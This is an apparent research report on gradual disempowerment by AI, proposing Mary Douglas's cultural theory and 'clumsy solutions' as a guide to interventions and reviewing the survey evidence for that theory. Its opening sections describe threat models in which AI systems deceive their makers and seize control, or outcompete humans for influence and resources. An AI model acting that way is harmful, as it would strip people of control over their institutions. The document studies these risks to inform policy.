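# Clumsy Solutions and Cultural Theory as a Guide to Interventions Against AI-Driven Disempowerment

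## How people could lose influence to AI, and what a clumsy solution is

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation step by step. Older accounts of AI catastrophe mostly describe a quicker event, in which a system deceives its makers and seizes control, or people use one as a weapon. Gradual disempowerment can happen without either, as firms, governments and households hand over work a piece at a time, mostly for sensible reasons. People end up with little say over the institutions they live under, even though the AI systems follow their instructions.

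*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) sets out the version of the argument that later writers build on or attack. The same six authors presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Raymond Douglas, one of the six, should not be confused with Mary Douglas, the anthropologist whose work lies behind clumsy solutions.

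### Why institutions serve people, and how that could stop

Economies, cultures and states mostly produce things that people want, though nothing guarantees it. Kulveit and colleagues describe two kinds of pressure behind this. People steer institutions explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also steer institutions implicitly, because institutions cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, so people are on both sides of most transactions. Someone can reliably buy a coffee because farmers, truckers and baristas need wages, and she can pay for it because somebody needs her work.

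States depend on people for taxes, clerks and soldiers, and even a dictatorship has to staff its security services with people who might refuse an order. The best real-world evidence in the argument comes from rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources, so they need their citizens less and tend to be less answerable to them. But rentier states still employ human officials and police, so they only show what happens when a state relies less on its citizens for revenue. The prediction about AI is that states will rely less on people in most of these ways at once.

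Culture has also depended on people, because beliefs, customs and art have so far spread only through human minds. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a rough limit on the harm it could do.

AI weakens both the explicit and the implicit pressures. A strike threatens an employer less when machines can do the job, and a household that loses its wages also loses its influence as a customer. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Songs, news and arguments no longer need a human audience when AI systems make them and pass them among themselves.

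All this depends on the strong assumption that AI will become a better substitute for people across nearly all cognitive work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people could move to other work. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stalls halfway, people keep much of their leverage, meaning whatever lets them make institutions respond to them.

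People would let this happen mostly because of competition. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a plausible order of events. A financial firm deploys AI trading systems and beats its rivals, so the rivals copy it. Nobody feels disempowered at this stage, because the first adopters are winning. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI and watches the share price fall, or officials discover that they don't understand the systems behind a public service well enough to change them. Kulveit and colleagues add a loop that starts even earlier. Once people expect a skill to be automated, they stop investing in it, and the shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary. They also expect losses in one of the three systems to spread to the other two.

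People may be least likely to notice losing influence over culture. *Memetic Capture* (2026) points out that culture forms the preferences by which people would judge a cultural change, so a shift that AI drives can feel like a change in what they want. Boycotts and elections would then fail because no one would feel wronged. But the concern is also hard to test, because if people endorse their new tastes, it is unclear what evidence would distinguish capture from the ordinary changes in taste that every generation goes through.

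How bad would it be? Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees.

Relative disempowerment means that people keep or even increase their wealth and comfort while their share of influence shrinks. They might live on capital income, redistribution or a universal basic income. GDP rises, crime falls and elections continue, but politicians increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law is. The authors compare the cultural form of this disempowerment to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists produce and distribute remarkable work with modern tools while their cultures remain marginal within modern states.

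Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or the supply chains people need might decay because serving people is no longer profitable.

The authors consider even the relative form an enormous loss, since humanity could no longer direct resources to ends of its own choosing. Not everyone will agree, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under the management of benevolent AI, though it says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. The instability of the relative form may be more worrying. People without leverage stay comfortable only as long as the institutions above them keep providing for them, and by then they have no way to make those institutions continue.

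### Delegation and concentration

This debate often conflates two kinds of loss. One is delegation, in which people hand AI systems decisions or tasks they used to handle themselves. The other is concentration of influence, in which a few firms, states or individuals gain control over AI, and through it over other people. Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often focuses on power concentrating in a small group of humans, and they ask readers to also consider that AI systems may gain power at the expense of humans generally. The worry about delegation goes back to at least 2001, when *Ethics, Regulation and the New Artificial Intelligence, Part I* treated the choice of which decisions to delegate to machines as a key concern.

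Either loss can occur without the other. For example, delegation would occur without concentration if a hundred thousand independent shopkeepers each let a free, openly available AI program choose suppliers and set prices. No firm or official would gain any power over the shops, but what they stock and which suppliers survive would no longer follow from anyone's judgement.

Influence can become concentrated in a few people without being delegated to AI. For example, one company might have the only AI system able to design a certain class of new medicines, work that no person could do before. Its directors, all human, would decide which countries may buy the medicines and on what terms. A dozen people would then have power over millions, even though no decision or task had passed from a person to a machine.

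The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of loss can fail to address the other. An antitrust case would not help the shopkeepers, who face no monopolist. Requiring a human to approve every important decision would change nothing at the medicine company, where humans already do. The two losses will often happen together. When a ruler replaces soldiers with autonomous weapons, for example, the soldiers lose their discretion to the machines and their bargaining power to the ruler.

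### Would owners of obedient AI stay in control?

The main objection to the argument is that owners lose nothing to machines that do what their owners want. If people own the AI systems, set their goals, collect the proceeds and can switch them off, they remain in charge, however little work they do.

Kulveit and colleagues reply, in part, that they expect AI labour to run too fast, and on too large and complex a scale, for owners to oversee it closely. Each system can meet its local instructions while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people need. They also cite an essay by Millidge (2025), who argues that owning capital does not preserve power through a period of rapid growth. His example is the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

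That example is weaker evidence than it seems. The entrepreneurs were people, so it shows power moving from one group of human owners to another and leaves open whether power can leave human hands. The argument about competition is stronger. An owner may be fully able to overrule an AI and still not do it, because rivals who let their AI decide would take the business. This argument works best in crowded markets and among rival states. A monopolist, or a government with no serious rival, can overrule its machines and absorb the losses. So the objection is strongest where influence is already concentrated, and it only claims that owners keep control, which offers little reassurance to people who own nothing.

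### What the authors propose

Kulveit and colleagues sort possible interventions into four categories and hold that a robust response needs progress in each.

| Category | Two examples |
|---|---|
| Measuring human influence | Count AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital; track the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make |
| Limiting AI influence | Require human oversight of critical decisions; tax AI-generated revenue progressively |
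| Strengthening human influence | Build faster and more representative democratic processes; develop AI delegates that advocate for a person's interests |
| System-wide alignment | Research "ecosystem alignment", or how human values and agency can last in systems that mix people and AI; develop frameworks for a whole civilisation of interacting people and AI systems, with help from fields such as systems ecology and institutional economics |

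They acknowledge that the list has weaknesses. Limits on AI reduce the value people get from it, and the greater the loss, the stronger the incentive to evade the limits. A country that adopts strict limits alone may also fall behind others, so the authors expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. If AI is already shaping what voters want, stronger democratic control makes the state more exposed to that influence. The fourth category is closer to a research programme than to a policy. The authors write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

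The list also leaves open how to combine different kinds of intervention when they conflict, and who should settle the conflict. It includes top-down rules, market-based tools (conditional prediction markets, in which people bet on what would follow from a given decision) and better channels for ordinary citizens.

### Clumsy solutions

The literature on clumsy solutions grew up around problems other than AI-driven disempowerment. The law professor Michael Shapiro coined the term "clumsy institution" for an arrangement that avoids choosing one of several contradictory definitions of a problem and discarding the rest. Thompson and Verweij (2004), in *The Case for Clumsiness*, tied the idea to cultural theory. This theory, which Mary Douglas began, holds that people organise social life in four basic ways (hierarchy, individualism, egalitarianism and fatalism), each of which reveals part of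 any public problem. A clumsy solution is a policy or institution in which each of these perspectives is heard and answered by the others, and which uses something from each. An elegant solution builds on one definition of the problem and excludes the others. On climate change, for instance, Thompson and Verweij wanted to combine bureaucratic measures with risky entrepreneurship, technological progress, frugality and international solidarity. The term has since reached public management, where NLC's *Systems Leadership*, a paper for leaders of British public services, recommends clumsy solutions for "wicked" problems, which cut across several organisations and resist a linear fix.

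Gradual disempowerment looks like a candidate for a clumsy solution because people disagree about what the problem is, as well as what to do about it. One person sees machines making decisions that people ought to make. Another sees a handful of companies with too much power, and a third sees ordinary technical progress that nervous officials might spoil. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) analyses how narratives about AI risk constrain what governments decide, and describes how those who fear an apocalypse from artificial general intelligence press for technical alignment research and global containment. A government that adopts a single account is likely to adopt its remedies and blind spots too. Since nobody yet knows which account is right, it makes some sense to keep several under consideration and require their supporters to answer one another.

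That is a reason to try the idea, but it doesn't show that the idea works against AI-driven disempowerment. A mixture of half-measures can leave every party feeling consulted without slowing the loss of influence. Clumsy solutions also depend on parties being able to make each other listen, and people risk losing that ability to AI.

Research applying cultural theory, or the values it describes, to AI has so far dealt mainly with public attitudes. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses the theory to study how American adults see the risks of AI and how those views relate to their concerns about driving safety. *What governs attitudes towards AI* reports that individualism and egalitarianism are among the values that drive opinion. The closest work on remedies is *Memetic Capture*, which offers a pluralistic policy framework for the cultural part of gradual disempowerment. A limited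 search in October 2026 found no published work applying clumsy solutions to gradual disempowerment, so this report pieces that application together from two separate literatures.

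## Grid, group and the four ways of organising social life

A clumsy solution has to draw on every perspective, so its designer needs a list of perspectives and some reason to think the list is complete. Mary Douglas built such a list by studying how people organise their dealings with one another. According to a 2018 article in La Vie des idées, she worked throughout her career to model how a few basic forms of social organisation affect how people classify, perceive, know and act.

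The idea grew out of a challenge to Douglas's claim, in *Purity and Danger* (1966), that people everywhere react badly to things that are out of place. According to her lecture *A History of Grid and Group Cultural Theory* (online copy 2023), Basil Bernstein, who studied how British families control their children, told her that some people don't mind disorder. His example was a painter so absorbed in his work that he relieves himself in the studio sink, next to the coffee mugs, and cares about order only on his palette and canvas. Douglas accepted the point and tried to explain why some people care more about order than others. She gave her first answer in *Natural Symbols* (1970) and reworked it in *Cultural Bias* (1978). In *Cultural Theory* (1990), Michael Thompson, Richard Ellis and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky turned her method of comparison into a general theory.

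### Two dimensions and four combinations

Group is the extent to which commitment to a social unit limits what a person thinks and does. According to Thompson and Verweij, it rises with the number of things members do together, the time they spend on them and the difficulty of joining. A churchgoer who attends once a year is weakly tied to the church, and a nun is very strongly tied to it. Where group is low, people choose their associates one by one as their interests change, which gives them freedom but leaves nobody obliged to help them in hard times.

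Grid is the extent to which assigned roles limit what a person does. It is high when gender, age, descent or office decides who may do what, and low when people can compete or negotiate for roles. Prospect's *Mary Douglas remembered* gives a large corporation and a traditional agrarian society as examples of high grid. Bernstein's research provided examples from family life. In what he called positional families, the youngest child goes to bed first, everyone has a set place at the table, and the boys wash the car while the girls do the bedrooms. In personal families, children can demand reasons for any rule and bargain over bedtime.

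Cultural theorists have defined grid differently. Douglas's essay for The American Interest, *Natural Symbols (1973)* (2007), defines grid to include general rules that bind everybody, such as traffic rules and hygiene rules for fishmongers. Thompson and Verweij treat rules that guarantee an equal chance to compete as a sign of low grid. So strict hygiene rules raise the grid of a fish market on Douglas's definition, but leave it low on theirs as long as any trader who complies can have a stall. Thompson and Verweij's narrower definition is more useful because almost every modern setting is full of general rules, and a measure that rises with all of them would hardly distinguish a market from a barracks.

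The two dimensions give four combinations:

| | Low group | High group |
|---|---|---|
| High grid | Fatalism: other people fix your role, and you have no group behind you | Hierarchy: everyone has a place in a larger whole |
| Low grid | Individualism: people bargain and compete for themselves | Egalitarianism: members share a strong bond and have no ranks |

Each combination, together with the beliefs that justify it, is called a solidarity. The names of the four solidarities vary between authors. Douglas came to call hierarchy "positional" because the word "hierarchy" drew so much hostility. She also wrote of enclaves and isolates where others write of egalitarianism and fatalism. Richard Fardon's *Mary Douglas: An Intellectual Biography* (1999) has separate diagrams for the first and revised editions of *Natural Symbols*, and another that lists synonyms for the four quadrants.

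### The beliefs that go with each setting

People need reasons to accept the way they live. Cultural theorists hold that these reasons include a view of nature and of other people, and that each solidarity has its own view. Thompson and Verweij describe these views roughly as follows.

| | Nature | Human nature | Fairness | Trust | Response to danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Stable up to limits that experts can find | Flawed, but firm institutions can improve people | Shares go by rank or, today, by need as experts judge it | Placed in long-lasting institutions | Find the limits and enforce them by law |
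| Individualism | Robust; it recovers from anything | Self-seeking | Those who put most in get most out | Offered first, then withdrawn from anyone who abuses it | Trial and error in free markets |
| Egalitarianism | Fragile and interconnected | Caring, until markets and hierarchies corrupt people | Everyone ends up equal | Placed in equals, never in institutions that distribute unequally | Strict precaution and a simpler life |
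| Fatalism | Without rhyme or reason | Fickle | Not to be found in this life | Placed in nobody | "Why bother?" |

Thompson pictures each view of nature as a ball on a surface, in a chapter that the P2P Foundation excerpted as *Four solidarities plus one*. The individualist's ball sits in a basin and rolls back however hard anyone pushes it. The egalitarian's ball balances on an upturned basin, where a small push can send it off for good. The hierarchist's ball sits in a dip between two humps, so moderate pushes are safe but hard ones aren't. For fatalists, the ball responds the same way wherever they push it, so they can't learn anything from pushing.

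Each picture of nature makes a way of organising look sensible. For example, if nature recovers from anything, nobody needs permission to experiment, whereas if it has limits that only specialists can locate, specialists need authority. Thompson adds that contradictory pictures can coexist only while there is enough uncertainty about how the world is. The theory should therefore be most useful in disputes where the facts are unclear.

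The entries on trust draw on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither cheated. Traders who expect to meet again can do well by cooperating first and then copying the other's last move, but in a single encounter with a stranger, cheating is the better choice. Fatalists live among people whom nobody can hold to a promise, so their distrust is reasonable. Douglas observed that fatalists have few friends, are rarely consulted, and often blame the world's problems on a conspiracy by an unnamed "they".

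*Cultural theory and risk* (Tansey and O'Riordan, 1999) summarises Douglas and Wildavsky's explanation, from *Risk and Culture*, of why people with strong ties and no ranks see nature as fragile. A voluntary group of friends and neighbours starts with no one who has the authority to assign roles, so its members adopt equality largely for lack of an alternative. They then struggle to keep the group together, and an outside danger gives people a reason to stay.

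The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. Douglas later admitted that she and Wildavsky started with a negative view of such groups. Her account was also too narrow. Emmanuel Sivan studied Israeli fundamentalist groups that are small, closed and egalitarian, but receive money and moral support from the society around them. Their leaders had much less reason to fear defection than Douglas expected. So the sense of siege depends partly on how outsiders treat a group, which neither grid nor group measures.

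### Where five settings fall

In a street market, stallholders decide what to sell, haggle over prices and owe one another little, so grid and group are both low and the setting is individualist. If the council allowed pitches to pass only from parent to child, grid would rise.

A volunteer cooperative, such as a food shop whose members share the work and make decisions together, is egalitarian because group is high and grid is low. It may not stay that way. Douglas noted that anyone who tries to exercise influence in such a group is soon accused of free-loading or of trying to split it. Some groups turn to a charismatic leader, and others decide by lot. A cooperative that hires a manager and gives everyone fixed duties has moved towards hierarchy. Thompson and Verweij describe a similar move at Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth.

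Monasteries are harder to place. Thompson and Verweij use one as their extreme case of high group, because monks give up private property and depend on the community for everything. A monastery that also has an abbot, a set of offices and a strict timetable looks like a hierarchy. Yet Douglas lists monks, along with hermits, among people who may choose to be isolates because it frees them from responsibility and pressure. Both can be right about different monks. One who has eaten, prayed and farmed with his brothers for forty years belongs to a strong group, while one who lives under a strict rule in a solitary cell may hardly belong to a group at all.

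An army is similarly hard to classify, because the answer depends on whose position in it we look at. A regiment whose members train and live together for years is hierarchical. But Douglas includes soldiers, along with prisoners and closely supervised servants, among possible isolates. A conscript whose officers move him to a new unit every few weeks has to follow orders but doesn't develop comradeship with the other soldiers.

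A final example is a driver who gets her work through an app, a small case of delegation in which software makes decisions that a dispatcher used to make. The app chooses her passengers, sets the fare and scores her performance. She works alone and has nobody to argue with. Her working day looks like high grid and low group, the combination called fatalism.

Yet nobody assigned the driver to her job by birth or rank, and she can choose her own hours. Thompson and Verweij would count both as signs of low grid. But grid covers both how people get into a role and how tightly the role controls them afterwards. These mostly match for a serf or a junior clerk in an old bureaucracy, whereas the driver entered freely and has little freedom now. Individualism fits her better if she can turn down fares and switch between competing apps. Fatalism fits better if every app treats her alike and a bad score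 can end her income. If the drivers organise and bargain together, group rises and her classification changes again.

### People move between settings

A nurse might move through all four patterns in one day. She takes orders on a hospital ward (hierarchy), haggles over a second-hand bicycle (individualism), joins a tenants' meeting that decides everything by consensus (egalitarianism), and has a benefits claim refused without explanation (fatalism). Douglas expected people to move between patterns like this, sometimes by choice and sometimes because circumstances force them. Thompson calls a person who lives in several patterns a "dividual". He notes that people who try to run their whole lives on one pattern, whom we call fanatics, are hard to live with.

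"Hierarchist" is shorthand for someone acting in, or defending, a hierarchical setting. Pierides and Sewell, in a chapter on Douglas and organisations, see this focus on settings as an advantage of grid and group, because it lets researchers study institutions without reducing them to individual choices. Tansey and O'Riordan similarly argue that cultural theorists predict a small number of shared outlooks and don't try to account for every difference in individual perception. Tansey and O'Riordan also complain that researchers eager to test the theory gave the typology too much attention and misread it. The focus on settings also complicates the survey evidence, since questionnaires measure individuals' beliefs.

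But if this defence means that no particular person has to hold the beliefs that match a setting, it is unclear which observations would count against the theory. Verweij (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Constrained Relativism*, also acknowledges that it is still unclear why public debates tend to split into quite pure versions of the four outlooks when people mostly live in mixed settings.

### The same four at every scale

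Thompson and Verweij argue that the four solidarities recur at every level of social life, from households to international bodies. They call this fractal, after shapes whose parts resemble the whole. On their account, the patterns inside families, firms and ministries combine into the same four patterns at the level above.

In a body that administers a treaty, the secretariat applies procedures while national delegations trade concessions. Campaigners demand that poor countries get an equal say, and some small delegations attend without expecting to change anything. The campaigners' own office may have a finance director who insists on the rules and a fundraiser who would rather make deals. Calling the campaign "egalitarian" describes its position in the treaty talks, but not how its staff work together.

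The claim is useful as a warning against labelling whole organisations, but it also makes the theory easy to confirm, because an observer who can change scale at will should be able to find all four solidarities almost anywhere. Douglas guarded against this by first choosing a clearly defined and reasonably stable "world", then settling on indicators of group and regulation while holding other things equal.

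According to Douglas, David Bloor's 1982 study of mathematicians in nineteenth-century Germany compared three types of university and found that the way mathematicians treated a famous anomaly depended on where their departments fell on the grid-group diagram. This is better evidence than picking out four voices in a debate, because a researcher can describe how a department is organised without knowing what its members think about the anomaly.

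### Why four, and why no middle?

Grid and group measure degree, so it is unclear how they can produce four distinct kinds of social life. Height also varies by degree, but it doesn't divide people into exactly two kinds, tall and short. Thompson and Verweij accept that this objection is reasonable and illustrate it with knots, since no movement along a dimension turns a reef knot into a granny knot.

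"A hundred, or a million, types of cultural bias may be out there," Douglas wrote, but three, four or five are enough for explanation. Four is therefore a convenient number. This is reason enough to use the types as a checklist, but someone who has heard all four perspectives hasn't necessarily heard everyone.

Thompson and Verweij prefer a stricter answer, which Manfred Schmutzer and Wyllis Bandler published in the *Journal of Cybernetics* in 1980. Schmutzer and Bandler replace grid with a distinction between open and closed, and group with one between weak and strong connectedness. They express the possible ways of organising as a transaction matrix, roughly a table of the dealings between people. The matrix has only four solutions, which match the four solidarities. According to Schmutzer, no type can turn into another unless the principal conditions change. On this view, "high" and "low"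 are only rough signs of which structure a setting has.

This works in part. A continuous measure is compatible with separate kinds, as temperature is with ice and water. But a result about a matrix applies only to settings that meet its assumptions. If every setting must be either open or closed, and either weakly or strongly connected, four kinds follow by arithmetic alone. It is harder to show that real settings have no stable position in between, and only observation can do that. Verweij and Thompson endorsed the matrix as the best solution in 2004, but in 2007 Verweij still wrote that getting four kinds from two continuous dimensions "remains problematic", and that the search for a proper definition of grid and group continued.

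Defenders can reply that apparent middle cases are mixtures. An office that runs by rank from Monday to Thursday and by consensus on Friday mixes two solidarities. In a middle case, rank would have some influence on every decision without settling any of them. The strict version of the theory allows mixtures but not stable middle cases, though an observer will often struggle to tell the two apart. It seems safest to treat the four solidarities as reference points and to expect some settings to lie between them.

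### Thompson's hermit

In 1982 Thompson proposed a third dimension, the scope a person has for manipulating others, which Douglas took to mean power. He also added a fifth type, the hermit. He explains his reasoning in the P2P Foundation's *The fifth solidarity*, another excerpt from his book *Organising and Disorganising*. People who move further into any of the four solidarities become more entangled in coercive relationships. Individualists acquire followers to whom they have promised rewards, hierarchists take on more obligations, egalitarians become more like everyone else, and fatalists become more excluded. Hermits dislike this entanglement and choose to keep their dealings with others to a minimum, whereas fatalists are alone because others shut them out.

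Thompson also includes the hermit in the typology. Markets combine equality of opportunity with competition, while hierarchies combine inequality with limits on competition. Equality without competition gives egalitarianism, and inequality with competition gives fatalism. Thompson places the hermit where the equality and competition axes cross, and calls this an "all-zero" permutation. This fits awkwardly with the claim that the transaction matrix has only four solutions, since the count now depends on whether the all-zero case qualifies as one.

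Thompson places John Maynard Keynes close to the hermit's position, partly because Keynes dismissed long-range thinking. But Keynes spent the Second World War at the Treasury working out how to defeat Nazi Germany. If someone in that job can be close to a hermit, the term seems to describe an attitude more than a way of organising. Whether hermits have their own way of organising matters little for public policy, because true hermits stay out of the disputes that a clumsy solution has to settle.

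### Does the theory explain change?

Douglas conceded that her first version was static. It could place a community on the diagram but could not explain movement. Thompson and Wildavsky added rivalry. In their version, the solidarities compete for members, prestige and resources, and the supporters of each define themselves against the others. Verweij considers it a strength of any clear typology that researchers can describe change as some forms of organisation growing while others shrink.

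That may still be only a new label. Saying that a firm became bureaucratic because hierarchy grew stronger just restates the observation. Explaining the change requires identifying what moves people from one setting to another.

In her discussion of economic development, Douglas described how active, responsible people become apathetic. New landlords take their land, or new industries have no work for them, and they find that others now set the terms and that they have no allies. She used this account against economists who blamed traditional culture when poor people failed to take up opportunities. Researchers could test her claim by checking whether the apathy came before or after the loss of land or work.

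Other changes surprised the theorists. Early accounts described egalitarian groups as good at short bursts of protest but little else. Then activists in Nepal who opposed plans for high dams used new communications technology to quickly gain support from human rights programmes and charities around the world. They won little compromise, but Douglas acknowledged that they were more effective than early versions of her theory would have predicted. The technology that helped them had nothing to do with grid or group. So the theory can suggest how people will respond when their circumstances change, but it is much less useful for predicting what will change those circumstances. Verweij judged in 2007 that most applications of the theory had only shown that the different voices can be found in public debates, and that Douglas's hope of explaining things like war, nationalism and famine remained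 largely unfulfilled.

### Left and right, and two rival lists

The four types draw distinctions that the left-right spectrum does not. A simpler division, with egalitarians on the left and everyone else in the centre or on the right, would put individualists, who want open competition, next to hierarchists, who defend tradition and rank. It would also hide divisions on the left. Douglas quotes a comparison by Dipak Gyawali, a Nepalese engineer and former minister, of two left-wing camps in China since the 1950s that disagreed about how to organise people. Maoists promoted small hydropower schemes controlled by communes, while Stalinists wanted heavy industry controlled by the bureaucracy. Fatalists have no natural place on the spectrum. Only survey evidence can show whether the distinctions between the four types help to predict what people think.

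Thompson and Verweij acknowledge that their types overlap with many older lists, including Albert Hirschman's three reactions to an organisation in decline: leaving (exit), complaining (voice) and sticking with it (loyalty). Exit comes most easily to individualists, voice to egalitarians and loyalty to hierarchists. None of the three describes fatalists well, because they have nowhere better to go, nobody who listens and nothing to be loyal to. Hirschman's list also classifies actions rather than ways of organising social life. One person can choose between these actions in almost any setting, as when a member of a cooperative complains for a year and then quits.

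The anthropologist Alan Fiske's four relational models look like a closer match, but only three of them fit easily. Communal sharing, in which people treat a group's members as one, pairs with egalitarianism. Authority ranking, in which they defer to status, pairs with hierarchy, and market pricing, in which they deal in prices and ratios, pairs with individualism. In the fourth model, equality matching, people keep things even between separate individuals, which looks nothing like fatalism.

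Verweij also objects that Fiske's categories overlap, because traders in a perfectly competitive market are both equal peers and users of prices. Fiske accepts some overlap and argues that the more complex models contain the simpler ones. Verweij works on cultural theory himself, so he has a stake in the comparison, and cultural theorists also find mixtures nearly everywhere. Fiske reports broadly consistent results among American, Bengali, Chinese, Korean and Vai subjects, but he excludes relations of extreme distrust from his models as "asocial". Anyone who used his list to check whose view was missing from a decision could easily overlook the people who expect nothing from the decision.

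## Whether surveys find the four types

Cultural theory is about settings, but it is much easier to collect evidence by questioning individuals. For his 1990 doctoral thesis at the University of California, Berkeley, Karl Dake wrote the questionnaire that most later researchers adapted. He composed statements about society to match hierarchy, individualism and egalitarianism, and added some more experimental ones for fatalism. Respondents rate how far they agree with each statement and get a separate score for each solidarity, so someone can score high on several or on none.

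Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, list twenty statements from a British version, five for each solidarity. These are four of them:

| Solidarity | Statement |
|---|---|
| Hierarchy | "I think there should be more discipline in the youth of today." |
| Individualism | "In a fair system people with more ability should earn more." |
| Egalitarianism | "If people in this country were treated more equally we would have fewer problems." |
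| Fatalism | "Cooperating with others rarely works." |

Nearly all the questionnaire's statements are about what people believe rather than how they live. Respondents don't have to report who sets their working hours or how many evenings a week they spend with the same people, so the questionnaire doesn't measure grid or group.

Dake, working partly with Wildavsky, compared the scores with how worried Californians were about problems in society. People who scored high on egalitarianism tended to worry about technology and the environment, those who scored high on hierarchy about social deviance, and those who scored high on individualism about the economy, broadly as cultural theorists expected. But Marris, Langford and O'Riordan (1996) note in *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks* that the links were not very strong, and that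 people who scored high on hierarchy also tended to score high on individualism. Sjöberg (1998) adds in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception* that Dake left out several hazards that had no significant link with any of the scales, which would make the pattern look tidier than it was.

### Tests in Norwich and France

Marris and colleagues ran a more demanding test on 131 residents of Norwich, in interviews averaging 57 minutes. Respondents rated thirteen risks, from sunbathing to nuclear power, on how risky each one was, how many people it killed, how many it injured, how much it harmed things other than people, and how acceptable it was. The researchers also reworked Dake's statements to reduce overlap among the four scales.

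Before analysing the answers they made 25 predictions, such as that egalitarians would worry about nuclear power and hierarchists about mugging. Eighteen were correct. But no correlation between a cultural scale and a risk rating was higher than 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The scales explained at most 11 to 14% of the variance in risk ratings (the paper gives slightly different maximums in different places). A rival approach, which asks people about qualities of each risk, such as how much they dread it and whether it will harm future generations, explained up to 50%. The same three researchers wrote a journal article about this comparison, *A Quantitative Test of the Cultural Theory of Risk Perceptions* (1998).

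Eighteen out of 25 is a somewhat generous count. A prediction passed if it held for any of the five ways of rating risk, so each had five chances to pass. Some of the predictions came from earlier surveys, including Dake's, so part of the success is a repeat of known results.

Some predictions failed. Cultural theorists expected individualists to fear war, because war ruins trade and contracts, yet people with high individualism scores worried about it less. Marris and colleagues suggest that respondents were thinking of the Balkan war on the news, which did little harm to British business. Cultural theorists also expected hierarchists to worry about the ozone layer, because governments and scientific experts did, but people with high hierarchy scores worried about it less. Perhaps public disagreements between experts had weakened hierarchists' trust. Both explanations are plausible, but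 almost any failed prediction can be explained away like this.

The French survey was much larger. Brenot and colleagues used interviews from May 1993 with 1,022 people, chosen to match the French population by age, sex, occupation and region. The survey included twenty of Dake's statements and twenty risks, and the highest correlation was only 0.20. Together, the four scales explained at most 6.3% (for terrorism) of the variance in how far people felt personally at risk. Egalitarianism accounted for more than half of the clear correlations, and individualism was almost unrelated to any of the risks.

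### Why critics and defenders read the same figure differently

Suppose a pollster has to guess how risky each of a thousand people considers nuclear power. If she knows nothing about them, her best strategy is to guess the average every time, and the variance is the average of her squared errors. If she then learns everyone's score on a cultural scale and adjusts her guesses, the explained variance is the percentage by which her average squared error falls. For a single scale, it equals the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.34 explains between 11 and 12% of the variance.

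That hardly helps her predict any one person's concern, because it reduces her typical error by only about 6%. But it tells her more about groups. If she splits the thousand people into a more egalitarian half and a less egalitarian half, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.34 means that about 61% of the first half will have above-median concern, compared with 39% of the second. That difference would be useful to anyone trying to predict where a planned reactor will meet opposition.

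Sjöberg cares about the first kind of prediction. He reviewed later studies, mainly European, and found that the cultural scales explained about 5% of the variance in perceived risk, which he considers very low. Some defenders blame imprecise scales, since random error in a measure weakens its correlations with other measures. Sjöberg replies that correcting for this error raises the figure only to 7%.

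Marris and colleagues obtained results much like his but drew a conclusion more favorable to the theory. They argue that asking people how much they dread something is almost the same as asking how risky they think it is, so dread is bound to predict perceived risk. By contrast, none of their cultural statements mentions risk, health, technology or the environment. They also stress the overall pattern. Of their 260 correlations, 77 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 13.

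The argument about dread is fair, but the count of 77 overstates the evidence because the correlations were not independent tests. Average ratings for deaths and injuries were nearly identical across the thirteen risks, so some correlations largely duplicate others. Age, sex, income and education are also conceptually distant from risk, yet they explained more than the cultural scales did, with a maximum of 28% in Norwich and 7.8% in France. They had an advantage in the French analysis, which used 22 terms for background characteristics and only four for culture. Even so, the cultural scales added a little explanatory power beyond background for sixteen of the twenty French risks.

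### How many people fit one type

Only 14% of the Norwich respondents scored above the midpoint on exactly one of the four scales: fourteen egalitarians, three hierarchists, one individualist and no fatalists. Marris and colleagues then compared scores with the sample average instead of the midpoint. Their strictest rule required one score well above average and the other three below it, and 16% of respondents met it. A looser rule was met by 32% and the loosest by 46%, so more than half the sample had no clear type under any of the rules.

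Dake never meant researchers to sort people in this way. Thompson would also expect mixed scores if most people live in several settings. Some of the mixing may come from the wording, since people can easily agree both that talent deserves reward and that the young need discipline. Fatalist statements are gloomier, and the average fatalism score in Norwich was 2.3 out of 5, while the other three averages were between 3.4 and 3.8.

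Fatalism has been hard to measure in other ways too. Researchers usually judge a scale's reliability by Cronbach's alpha, which rises towards 1 the more closely answers to the scale's statements move together. Many want at least 0.7. In France, Brenot and colleagues obtained 0.56 for fatalism, 0.57 for individualism, 0.60 for hierarchy and 0.44 for egalitarianism. They found these values acceptable because each scale had only five statements, and longer scales score higher. By the standard formula, a fatalism scale with ten statements of the same quality would reach about 0.72.

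Adding more statements to the scale wouldn't settle what it measures, however. Two of the French fatalism items express cynicism about other people, and agreement with them also correlated with hierarchy and individualism. Other researchers have left fatalism out or, in one American study, merged it with hierarchy.

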